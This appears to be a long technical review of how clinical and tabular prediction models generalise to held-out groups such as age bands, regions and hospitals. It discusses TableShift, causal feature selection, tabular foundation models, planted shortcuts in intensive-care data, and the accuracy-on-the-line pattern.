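Adding data from the target group brought large gains where a model had lost performance. On people up to 65, the ensemble trained on the over-80s improved from 0.924 to 0.957, recovering about five-sixths of the gap to 0.963. On the over-80s, adding a tenth of that group raised the youngest band's model from 0.851 to 0.905. The three middle bands' models had shown no loss on the over-80s, and the added data made each about half a point worse. Using 20% of the target group instead of 10% made no significant difference in either diagnostic task.

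The schizophrenia results are similar. For people up to 25, models trained on other age bands scored 10 to 15 points below the 0.811 achieved by the model trained on their own band. Adding about 37 people from the target band raised the scores to between 0.76 and 0.77. The abstract overstates the Alzheimer's disease results when it says the method exceeds 0.95 on all target groups, since every adapted model scored below that on the over-80s.

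The researchers also tried eight other methods, including IRM and domain-adversarial training, and none significantly improved on ERM. Such methods normally use either no data from the target group or only its inputs, without diagnoses. The weighted method's advantage over them is therefore mainly a reason to collect some labelled data from the target group. Borrowing data can help less between hospitals. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found outside data useful only when local data were scarce or unavailable.

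### Keeping every group in training

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, studied what a training method can achieve when no group is missing. They used records of 212,140 hospital patients at Stanford and of 21,139 and 30,680 patients in two intensive-care databases. Their models predicted death in hospital, and for the Stanford patients also a stay of at least seven days and readmission within 30 days. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, and compared ordinary ERM on all patients with four alternatives:

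- Train a separate model for each group.
- Balance the training batches so that each group supplies the same number of patients.
- Decide when to stop training, and which settings to use, by the score of the worst group instead of the average.
- Use distributionally robust optimisation, the family of methods that includes GroupDRO. They tried five versions, some of which allowed for group size or for how common the outcome was.

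Few methods beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM), either overall or for any particular group. For predicting hospital deaths at Stanford, separate models for each age band improved calibration for the two youngest bands, which had the lowest death rates. Choosing settings by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not improve results for the worst group. Robust optimisation across age bands reduced the AUC, especially for younger patients.

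At Stanford, any performance lost by using one model for all groups was too small for separate models to show a consistent benefit. Wang and colleagues may still be right in principle that the best single model for a mixed population is best for none of its groups. Even the smallest age band had 24,638 patients, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain every case in which separate models failed to help, though deaths among the young were rare. Pfohl and colleagues caution that the alternatives might do more for small datasets, simpler models or very unequal groups.

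### Absence, size and difficulty

Wang's age bands allow a rough division of one large difference. The ensemble trained on people up to 65 scored 0.963 on its own band and 0.851 on the over-80s, 11.3 points lower. Three steps make up the total:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| On the over-80s: trained on people up to 65 or on the over-80s | 5.7 | Absence of older people from training |
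| On the over-80s: trained on the over-80s or on ages 65–70 | 3.6 | Fewer training cases, or less clear ones |
| Best score on the over-80s or on people up to 65 | 2.0 | Difficulty of the test group |

The first step is the most reliable because the two training sets are almost the same size, with 312 people aged up to 65 and about 327 over 80. Leaving over-80s out of training cannot explain the second step, because the better model had not trained on any. That model trained on 421 people, which may have helped. But Wang and colleagues suggest that normal ageing makes the disease harder to distinguish in the over-80s, and this could make them poorer training examples as well as harder test cases.

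Race provides a clearer example of a loss caused by a small training set. The ensemble trained on 28 Asian participants scored 0.793 on White participants, compared with 0.959 for one trained on White participants. Training on the 1,537 White participants gave 0.959 on Asian participants, higher than the 0.888 from training on other Asian participants. If a difference between the groups were the main cause, scores should drop in both directions, although 28 people are too few to measure performance on Asian participants well.

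For difficulty, the best evidence is from Stanford, where every age band was in training. These are the results for predicting death in hospital with ERM, with the number of deaths calculated from the published rates:

| Age | Patients | Deaths (approximate) | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 24,638 | 170 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) |
| 30–45 | 47,177 | 290 | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| 45–55 | 28,847 | 520 | 0.82 (0.78–0.85) |
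| 55–65 | 37,717 | 950 | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) |
| 65–75 | 38,555 | 1,120 | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) |
| 75–90 | 35,206 | 1,440 | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |

The youngest and oldest bands have the same AUC, but probably for different reasons. Only about 40 of the deaths in the youngest band would have fallen in the test set, so its AUC is uncertain, and the model had few examples to learn from. The oldest band has the most deaths and was fully represented in training, yet a separate model did not improve its AUC. Death in older patients is probably hard to predict from these records. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that better results for such groups may require more patients or more informative measurements.

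The intensive-care study does not permit this kind of division, because the article does not separately report results on over-75s for a model whose training data included that age group. Cheng and colleagues have enough data to do this. They could train a second model on the same number of patients, drawn from all ages, and compare the two models on over-75s not used to train either.

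## Tabular benchmarks and the dispute over causal features

A result from splitting a dataset by age or cohort may not hold when the data is split by another variable. TableShift, a suite of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks by Gardner and colleagues, lets researchers compare many such splits at once. For most of the tasks, they took a single survey or hospital dataset and divided it by one attribute. Four tasks use the same American census survey, two use a telephone survey about health, and two use the Boston intensive-care records in MIMIC-III.

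### The health tasks

Seven of the tasks predict a medical outcome. This table compares the drop in accuracy for a tuned tree model, which combines many small decision trees, with the drop for a rule that answers "no" for everybody:

| Task | Grouping variable | Held-out group | Outcome rate, training groups → held-out group | Drop for the tree model (points) | Drop for always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
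| Death in hospital after intensive care | Insurance type | Medicare or Medicaid | 8.5% → 12.4% | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Time in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 1.2% → 7.5% | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients within 30 days | Admission source | Emergency room | 41.6% → 49.4% | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty level | Poorest families | 2.9% → 8.0% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
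| Diabetes | Race | Everyone except White non-Hispanic people | 12.7% → 17.4% | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hypertension | Body-mass category | Overweight or obese | 40.2% → 58.4% | 4.4 | 18.2 |
| Intensive-care stay over three days | Insurance type | Medicare | 39.8% → 45.6% | 3.4 | 5.8 |

The rule predicts that no one has the outcome, so its accuracy falls by as much as the outcome rate rises. In six of the seven tasks, its accuracy falls about as much as the tree model's, or more. A model's accuracy can therefore fall this much even if the model has learned nothing that could fail in a new group.

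Childhood lead is the extreme case. All 12 methods that Gardner and colleagues ran on it scored 97.1% on the training groups and 92.0% on the poorest families, the same as a rule that always predicts no high blood lead. The five-point gap therefore reflects a higher rate of high blood lead among the poorest children, not a difference in how well the models generalise.

Hypertension is a case where the rule is not a good standard of comparison. Among overweight people, always answering "yes" is the better constant answer and is right 58.4% of the time. The tree model beats the better constant answer by 8 points in the training group and by 5 in the held-out group, so its advantage shrinks by less than half.

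Predicting death in hospital is the only task where the tree model clearly loses more than the rule. But the in-distribution test set has only 890 patients, and CatBoost, a different tree method, lost 4.2 points instead of 6.3. The two insurance splits are also partly age splits, because Medicare covers Americans from age 65.

The sepsis split may put records from the same patient in both the training and test sets. The dataset has about 1.55 million hourly records from some 60,000 patients, and the description suggests that the 47-hour cut applies to the time elapsed at each record. If so, a patient who stays for three days could supply training records for the first two days and test records for the third. However, splitting on elapsed time avoids the distortion that comes from splitting on total length of stay.

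### The selection rule

Gardner and colleagues kept a known realistic split if tuned tree models lost at least one percentage point on it. When several groups could plausibly be held out, they tried each and kept the one with the largest drop. They repeated this until they found a realistic split that lowered performance.

For sepsis, they first split the data by hospital. This produced no drop in performance, so they split by time in intensive care instead. For readmission, they tried several of the 21 admission sources before choosing the emergency room.

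Gardner and colleagues divided the census survey by region for two tasks, holding out one region for food stamps and a different one for income. If they followed their rule, the published drops of 2.4 and 1.3 points are the largest among ten regions, so most regions lost less. These tasks include so many people that chance has little effect on which region is chosen, but it would matter in a small dataset. If ten groups all had a true drop of one point, and each measured drop had a standard error of one point, the largest measured drop would average about 2.5 points.

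One task, predicting who votes, may not meet their own criterion of a statistically significant gap. The drop is 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.6, which is compatible with no drop.

Because these tasks were selected this way, researchers who divide a new dataset by race or insurance type may not see a similar drop of about five points.

### Accuracy, outcome rates and robust methods

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and 19 types of model. Part of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, since nearly every model is right about unemployment over 90% of the time and about readmission roughly 60% of the time. But the pattern is also clear within one task, predicting which colleges have low completion rates. IRM had the lowest accuracy both in-distribution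 (87.9%) and out-of-distribution (74.6%), and CatBoost had the highest (95.7% and 88.5%).

Gardner and colleagues report that in-distribution accuracy and the change in outcome rate together explain 99% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. The 99% is probably too high. The same regression on their published figures, using one tree model per task, explains about 80%. It reaches 99% only if the variation is measured from zero instead of from the mean, as some software does for regressions without a constant term.

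The correlation of 0.71 between label shift and the size of the gap also depends heavily on a few tasks outside medicine, such as loan repayment and answers on a tutoring platform. There is no such pattern among the seven health tasks, where hypertension has by far the largest change in outcome rate but the second-smallest gap.

The abstract of the benchmark paper states that domain robustness methods can reduce gaps, at the cost of in-distribution accuracy. The averages behind this claim cover different tasks. Those for ordinary models include the tutoring platform, where accuracy fell by about 35 points. Gardner and colleagues did not run the methods that need domain labels on that task, because it has about 700 training schools. On the nine tasks that all these methods share, the averages are:

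| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 |
| GroupDRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 81.6% | 77.0% | 4.6 |
| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | 5.1 |
| VREx | 78.6% | 72.0% | 6.6 |

With the tutoring platform included, CatBoost's average gap is 6.8 points, so all of the specialised methods look more robust than CatBoost. Without the platform, none of these methods has a smaller gap than the ordinary neural network, and all are less accurate in both settings. This agrees with the DomainBed results on images.

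The comparison does not test every method fairly, though. On the four health tasks where Gardner and colleagues ran VREx, its accuracy was within half a point of always answering "no", both in and out of distribution. The models learned too little to show whether equalising risk across domains helps. The training domains for diabetes are also unclear. The suite lists several for this task, but according to the description of the split, the training data include only White non-Hispanic people.

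### Sorting features by cause and effect

If invariance methods fail to find stable relationships, a researcher could instead choose causal features by hand. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. Nastl and Hardt consulted medical and social research, official health guidance and a medical practitioner, and sorted each task's features into groups.

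They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. The wider "arguably causal" set adds features whose effect is plausible but uncertain, or may run in both directions. They called a feature anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. For diabetes, the groups were:

| Group | Examples | Reasoning |
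|---|---|---|
| Causal | Sex, education, having smoked in the past, marital status | Research links each to the risk of diabetes |
| Arguably causal | Obesity, current smoking, diet, exercise, mental health | They affect the risk, but people also change their habits after a diagnosis, and insulin can cause weight gain |
| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance | Diabetes raises the risk of these diseases, and its cost encourages people to get insurance |

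The dataset has 25 features. Four are causal, and the arguably causal set has 17, including those four. Nastl and Hardt trained models on each set with data from White non-Hispanic people and tested them on data from everyone else.

Models with all the features did best on diabetes, but the feature sets differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point. Always answering "no" is right for 87.3% of the training group and 82.6% of the held-out group. In TableShift, CatBoost with every feature reaches 87.7% and 83.3%.

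In all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, using all features gave the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, and the arguably causal features did at least as well as the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, the drop in accuracy from in domain to out of domain was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features. The causal features gave a clearly smaller drop only when predicting death in hospital, because the model using them predicted that almost everyone would survive.

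Much of this result comes from the small size of the causal feature sets. Nastl and Hardt found only five clearly causal features among 7,491 for the intensive-care tasks, and five among 46 for readmission. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only clearly causal features mostly predicted the more common outcome. Models with arguably causal features were more competitive, and in 15 tasks their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the drop with all features. The study is therefore good evidence against keeping only a handful of causes, but much weaker evidence that adding clearly non-causal features makes a model more robust.

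The five tasks with anti-causal features provide a more direct test. Used alone, these features did no better than always giving the same answer in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks. A high cholesterol reading may be of little use by itself but still help distinguish between two people with the same education and smoking history.

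### Could the sorting be wrong?

Nastl and Hardt expected some mistakes in how they had sorted the features, so they removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Almost none of the reduced sets beat the full set. The exception was the tutoring platform, where accuracy at new schools could improve if the model was not given the skill a question tested. This is odd, because the skill is one of the clearest causes of whether a pupil answers correctly.

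They also used algorithms to select the causes. Invariant causal prediction, the subset-testing method of Peters and colleagues, identified causes in only one of the six tasks they tried. Another standard algorithm did so in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of being unemployed. None of these selections improved on using all features.

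Only eight of the 16 tasks had enough data in two or more training domains to test causal methods such as IRM and VREx, which learn invariance from several domains. On all eight, these methods did not improve on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The other eight tasks help compare feature sets but provide no evidence about these methods.

Nastl and Hardt offer a reason why ordinary training may be enough. If the domains differ only in how much weight they give to the same kinds of people, the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the others. This holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if they depend on the outcome, as with the ambiguous waveform in the sleep example.

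### A reply from causal researchers

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the benchmark results do not count against causal theory. They re-examined plots in Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relationship to the outcome changes between domains. They picked income, public health insurance and voting, the three datasets in which causal features did worst compared with all features.

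Many features labelled causal or arguably causal changed the most. For income, these included place of birth and race. For public health insurance, they included age, personal income and difficulties with memory and sight. Many non-causal features hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some labels are wrong or unmeasured causes also affect the outcome. In either case, it is unsurprising that a model with more of the stable features did better.

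Some of these changes have a simpler explanation in the insurance task. Gardner and colleagues trained the models on people without disabilities and tested them on people with disabilities. People with impaired sight or memory should be rare in the training data, so the models had almost no chance to learn how those features relate to public insurance. The split created this problem whether or not disability causes people to have public insurance.

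A true cause can also look unstable when researchers examine it alone, as blood pressure does in the earlier stroke example if they ignore smoking. Plots of single features therefore cannot show by themselves that a feature is mislabelled.

### When the non-causal link reverses

Machlanski and colleagues show with simulated data when causal features should win. The outcome is:

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise

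Here x is the causal feature, r stands for one or more non-causal features, and s controls the link between r and the outcome. The training data and one test set have s = 1. The other test set has s = −1, which reverses that link. A linear regression on all the features beats one on x alone when s = 1 but does worse when s = −1.

A simple case shows how large the change has to be. Suppose there is one r, independent of x, both have a variance of 1, and so does the noise. The regression on all features learns the coefficient b, so its average squared error in the new domain is 1 + b²(1 − s)². The regression on x alone has an error of 1 + b²s². With b = 1:

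| s in the new domain | Error with all features | Error with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (link disappears) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (link reverses) | 5 | 2 |

Leaving out r helps only if the spurious link falls below half its original strength. This fits the argument, made by both sides, that causal features help only under strong shifts.

The example is about stability more than causality. Nothing in the equation distinguishes a cause from any other predictor, and if the coefficient of x, the causal feature, had reversed instead, it would have been better to drop x. Knowing which features are causal is useful only if causes are more stable than other features, which is disputed.

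The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, because its assumptions are unlikely to hold in these datasets. Machlanski and colleagues accept that researchers can rarely claim to have measured every cause, and that non-causal features may be stable across the domains in a study. Neither side claims that choosing causal features by hand improved accuracy on these benchmarks.

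Machlanski and colleagues consider it a weakness that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether features were stable before choosing them. But a hospital cannot make this check for a group whose outcomes it doesn't have. It can only compare its training groups and assume that features which are stable across them will also be stable in the new group. In practice, that makes the benchmark result more useful than the theory for a hospital deciding what to leave out of a model. The theory becomes more useful if the hospital has a specific reason to expect a feature's relationship with the outcome to change, such as a planned change in how doctors order a test. Nastl and Hardt mention changes in a hospital's information system as a case where causal methods might help.

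### Does added information explain the gains?

In their simulation, extra features helped by partly standing in for hidden causes that differ between domains. Reddy and colleagues tested whether the same is true in eight TableShift tasks, using the same three nested feature sets. If it is, a useful extra feature should increase the information that the model's features carry about the outcome within each domain. It should also reduce concept shift, which is the information the domain adds about the outcome once the features are known.

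To test this, they defined a sign consistency metric, which is the share of moves to a larger feature set where a change in accuracy came with the expected change in a given quantity. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Reddy and colleagues reported values for concept shift of 0.89 to 0.94 across five methods. For information within domains, the value was 0.89 for XGBoost (another tree method), 0.75 for an ordinary neural network and 0.64 for VREx. All the published values match a whole number of comparisons out of 36, so the gap between XGBoost and the neural network is probably five comparisons.

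Their average out-of-distribution accuracies are easier to interpret:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Almost all of XGBoost's gain comes from adding features beyond the few strictly causal ones. Adding the remaining features gains XGBoost another 0.3 points but slightly lowers accuracy for three of the five methods. These figures are averages over five random hyperparameter settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt compared the best models for each feature set, so the two results are compatible. A hospital with a well-tuned tree model loses nothing by including every feature, but should expect little improvement from the clearly non-causal ones.

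The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the accuracy results. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Reddy and colleagues estimate the concept shift in seven of the eight datasets at between 1.9 and 2.1. Nothing can provide more than 1 bit of information, or 0.69 in natural units, about a yes-or-no outcome, so the estimates are impossible as published and cannot establish that hidden causes differ between the domains. If the same estimator produced the values for the sign consistency metric, those are doubtful too.

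### Foundation models for tables

Since 2025, the strongest competitors to tree models have been tabular foundation models. Developers pretrain these models on very large numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A user then supplies a labelled table as context, and the model predicts outcomes for new rows without further training. Many of the artificial tables come from simulated causal systems, so the models might have learned to rely more on stable relationships.

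Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift splits. They split the childhood lead data by poverty level and the voting data by region, and used the suite's split of the home loan data by an outside estimate of credit risk. They left every model at its default settings and measured AUC, which does not change when only the outcome rates change.

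The AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest drops on childhood lead. The older models' five-point loss in accuracy on that task was no more than the rise in the number of children with high lead levels, but the newer models also became worse at ranking poor children by risk, which accuracy could not show. Drops on voting were small for the seven models that produced results. The other two needed too much memory.

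Models with a higher AUC on the training groups usually also had a higher AUC on the held-out group. Loza and colleagues conclude that foundation models are not inherently robust to these shifts and do better mainly because they fit the training groups better. This seems right for the three splits. Their comparison of pretraining data is less reliable, because they count Google's TabFM among the models trained on real tables but elsewhere describe its training tables as synthetic.

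They describe their study as the first of its kind, but *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) had already tested one foundation model on the diabetes, readmission and college tasks, with each dataset limited to 50,000 rows. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) evaluated two newer models on 14 datasets, including hospital readmission and income from the census survey. Half of the datasets consist of images or text that another model had first converted into table columns. The study aimed to detect harmful shifts, and the losses in accuracy ranged from benign to catastrophic, a wider range than the three splits suggest. A small drop on one split by region or poverty is therefore weak grounds for trusting the same model on another group.

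## Controlled experiments: does the split contain a harmful shift?

A model that does well on a held-out age group may have learned features that are reliable in every group, or a shortcut that happens to work in the held-out group too. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example from chest X-rays. In one dataset, many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model could score well by detecting tubes, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. If doctors treat patients of all ages in the same way, splitting these images by age would not expose the problem, because a tube would predict the diagnosis equally well in every age group.

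Researchers can find out what a split is able to detect by adding a shortcut themselves and controlling how it changes between groups.

### Planting shortcuts in hospital data

Zhang and colleagues did this with the intensive-care records of 30,680 patients in the American eICU database. Their models used the first 48 hours of data to predict death in hospital, and 11.5% of the patients died there. They trained the models on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested them on patients from the South. Patients from hospitals with no recorded region served as a validation domain.

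With the data unchanged, ERM had an AUC of 0.879 in the South. A model trained on all the regions scored 0.878, and one trained only on the South scored 0.852. Leaving the South out of training therefore cost nothing, and a researcher who stopped there might have called ERM robust. Zhang and colleagues then changed the same records in four ways:

- Corrupted label. They gave the model an extra input that copies the outcome but is wrong for a chosen share of patients. The share averaged 10%, 30% or 50% across the training regions, with 10 points between one region and the next. In the South the copy was wrong 90% of the time, so its meaning reversed.
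- Correlated noise. They added noise to each patient's weight at admission. The noise averaged λ for patients who died and −λ for survivors, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average λ in training was 1 or 2, and in the South it was −1. This imitates a measurement that is more extreme in sicker patients, but only in some hospitals.
- Biased sampling with the cause hidden. They removed patients at random until death rates differed sharply by sex. In the Midwest, 80% of the remaining men died and 5% of the women. In the South the figures were 10% and 50%. The model did not receive the patient's sex, but could partly infer it from other inputs.
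- Biased sampling with the cause observed. The patients were the same, but sex was one of the inputs.

If men in the Midwest died at the region's overall rate of 9.4%, the researchers had to discard about 97% of the surviving men to raise the death rate in the sample to 80%. Some of the loss of accuracy in these two experiments may therefore come from smaller training sets.

### When the specialised methods helped

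Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods, one of which was ERM. Four have not come up so far. RVP resembles VREx but penalises the standard deviation of the risks instead of their variance. IGA aligns the training gradients of the different domains, CORAL matches the means and covariances of their internal features, and MLDG simulates a move to a new domain during training. With settings chosen on the training regions, the AUCs in the South were:

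| Method | Data unchanged | Copy 10% wrong in training | Copy 30% wrong | Copy 50% wrong | Correlated noise | Sex hidden | Sex observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.879 | 0.305 | 0.694 | 0.865 | 0.556 | 0.766 | 0.652 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.317 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.614 | 0.776 | 0.657 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.862 | 0.557 | 0.760 | 0.648 |
| VREx | 0.873 | 0.349 | 0.702 | 0.871 | 0.571 | 0.757 | 0.654 |
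| RVP | 0.866 | 0.399 | 0.688 | 0.862 | 0.655 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| IGA | 0.873 | 0.400 | 0.726 | 0.869 | 0.565 | 0.782 | 0.618 |
| CORAL | 0.870 | 0.359 | 0.709 | 0.872 | 0.600 | 0.771 | 0.654 |
| MLDG | 0.876 | 0.350 | 0.687 | 0.857 | 0.548 | 0.756 | 0.656 |

When the copy was wrong half the time in training, it was nearly useless, so ERM barely used it and lost little in the South. When the copy was wrong only 10% of the time, ERM's score fell to 0.305, far below chance. This is the only corrupted-label setting in which the specialised methods clearly helped, by up to 9.5 points. In the 30% setting, the best specialised method beat ERM by 3.2 points, but judging by the spread over five repeats, the best of seven equally good methods would lead by about two points through luck.

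Even the clear gain has little practical value, because the best method reached only 0.400, while a model that ignored the copy would have scored about 0.88.

The noise experiments suggest that a strong shortcut is not enough for these methods to help. The table shows the most favourable of four settings, in which RVP gained 10 points. In the two settings with the strongest noise, ERM scored 0.209 and 0.244, and the best alternatives gained less than four points. The favourable setting may have worked because one of the three training regions had no shortcut (λ was 0, 1 and 2). This is uncertain because the paper's method description gives a smaller difference in λ between regions than its results do.

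Choosing settings on the validation domain made more difference than any training method, raising ERM from 0.305 to 0.678. The copy was wrong 50% of the time in that domain, halfway between the strongest training setting and the South. A hospital would need outcomes from an intermediate population to choose settings this way.

In the biased-sampling experiments, no method clearly beat ERM. Adding sex as an input lowered ERM's AUC by 11 points, because the model could then use the shortcut directly. Zhang and colleagues did not see this drop when they repeated the experiment with pneumonia on chest X-rays, where ERM scored 0.669 with sex and 0.640 without it, a difference within the noise. They still treat the drop as a general finding. The X-ray shift was also milder, since the link between sex and pneumonia disappeared in the test hospital instead of reversing.

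They suggest that specialised methods do worse on real data because real shortcuts are subtler and spread over many variables, whereas each planted shortcut involves only one. The training domains may also vary too little to show which relationships are unstable.

### Accuracy on the line

Few researchers know which shortcuts their data contain, so they need another way to tell whether a split disrupts those shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, look for evidence of this in the results of many models. On most benchmarks, including TableShift, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

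Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that if models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on the held-out group, this suggests that relying on a shortcut did not hurt accuracy on that group. If a shortcut raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered held-out accuracy, the models that relied on it most should do well on familiar data and badly on the held-out group. Many researchers welcomed the pattern because it suggests that improving a model on familiar data also improves it on new groups.

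They call a benchmark misspecified if it cannot reveal reliance on spurious features. Write A(f, d) for the accuracy of predictor f in domain d. For a well-specified split, the best predictor that uses every feature and the best one that uses only stable features should satisfy:

A(all features, training) > A(stable features, training)

A(all features, held-out) < A(stable features, held-out)

An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition in words: the non-causal correlations must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise outside the training distribution.

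Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited still show accuracy on the line and so fail. Colored MNIST, in its usual form, clearly passes because the link between colour and label reverses in one of its three domains (*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, 2022), like the low frequency in the artificial waves. But its creators built the reversal in. For real data, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual relationships. Moving from one age band to the next rarely causes such a disruption.

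### How weak the shortcut must become

A small example shows how demanding the condition is. Let the outcome y be +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a healthy one, with both equally common. The model has two inputs:

- x = a·y + noise, a measurement of the lung, which is the same in every group
- z = b·y + noise, a measurement of how much treatment equipment the image shows

The two noise terms are independent and each have variance 1. In the held-out group, the signal in z changes from b to k·b, so k = 1 means no change, k = 0 means the link has disappeared and k = −1 means it has reversed.

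The best rule on the training data predicts a collapsed lung when a·x + b·z is positive. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy in the held-out group is Φ((a² + k·b²) / √(a² + b²)). A rule that uses only x has an accuracy of Φ(a) everywhere. Setting the two equal and solving for k shows that ignoring the equipment is better when

k < a / (a + √(a² + b²))

If both inputs are equally informative, the threshold is 0.41. If the equipment's signal is twice as strong as the lung's, the threshold is 0.31. It is always below one half, which was the threshold in the regression example based on Machlanski and colleagues' simulation. With a = 1, the accuracies are:

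| Signal left in z in the held-out group (k) | Both inputs, b = 1 | Both inputs, b = 2 | Lung only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 91.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 81.2% | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 9.0% | 84.1% |

In the row for 0.5, the model that uses the shortcut still beats the one that ignores it, so a researcher who compared them on this split would choose the wrong model. The researcher might also think the split was a hard test, because it produces a gap of 6.5 or 7.7 points. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a split can be used to identify robust models.

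The relationship between the two accuracies isn't necessarily linear either. With b = 1 and k = 0.5, a rule that gives the equipment half the usual weight scores 91.0% in training and 86.8% in the held-out group. Giving the equipment more weight raises training accuracy but lowers held-out accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports this kind of moon-shaped pattern between subpopulations when the data contain a spurious correlation.

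The line can also rise when the shift is harmful. Suppose that the link reverses completely and we compare two models that both use the equipment, one of which reads the lung twice as well (a = 2 instead of a = 1). The weaker model's accuracy falls from 92.1% in training to 50.0% in the held-out group, and the better model's falls from 98.7% to 91.0%. The reversal harms both models, but the better one still scores higher in both groups. The line reveals a harmful shift only if the models differ mainly in how much they use the shortcut, and in practice they also differ in size, tuning and general quality.

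A falling line also does not prove that a shortcut has reversed. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a falling line on a version of Colored MNIST by adding wrong labels to the training data, even though the spurious correlation was only weaker in the test set, not reversed. The line rose when there were few wrong labels, or when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

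### Failures hidden in the average

The shift to a held-out group can look harmless on average even when the shortcut fails for some people in that group. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in standard benchmarks. For each dataset, they trained 710 to 4,200 models and recorded which held-out examples each model classified correctly. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size with the lowest possible correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

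They counted a correlation of −0.3 or below as a reversal of the usual pattern. This table gives the largest subset that met this standard for each dataset, with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models:

| Held-out data | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation in the subset | Rank correlation in the subset |
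|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
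| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that their conclusions don't change when they use rank correlation. This holds for most of the datasets, but for hospital 5 and the sketches the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably produce the original negative correlation. The X-rays and the comments are the strongest cases.

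The X-ray task was to distinguish images with any abnormal finding from images with none. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest. One pleural label applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The two groups also differed significantly in sex and race, but the paper does not list age among the differences.

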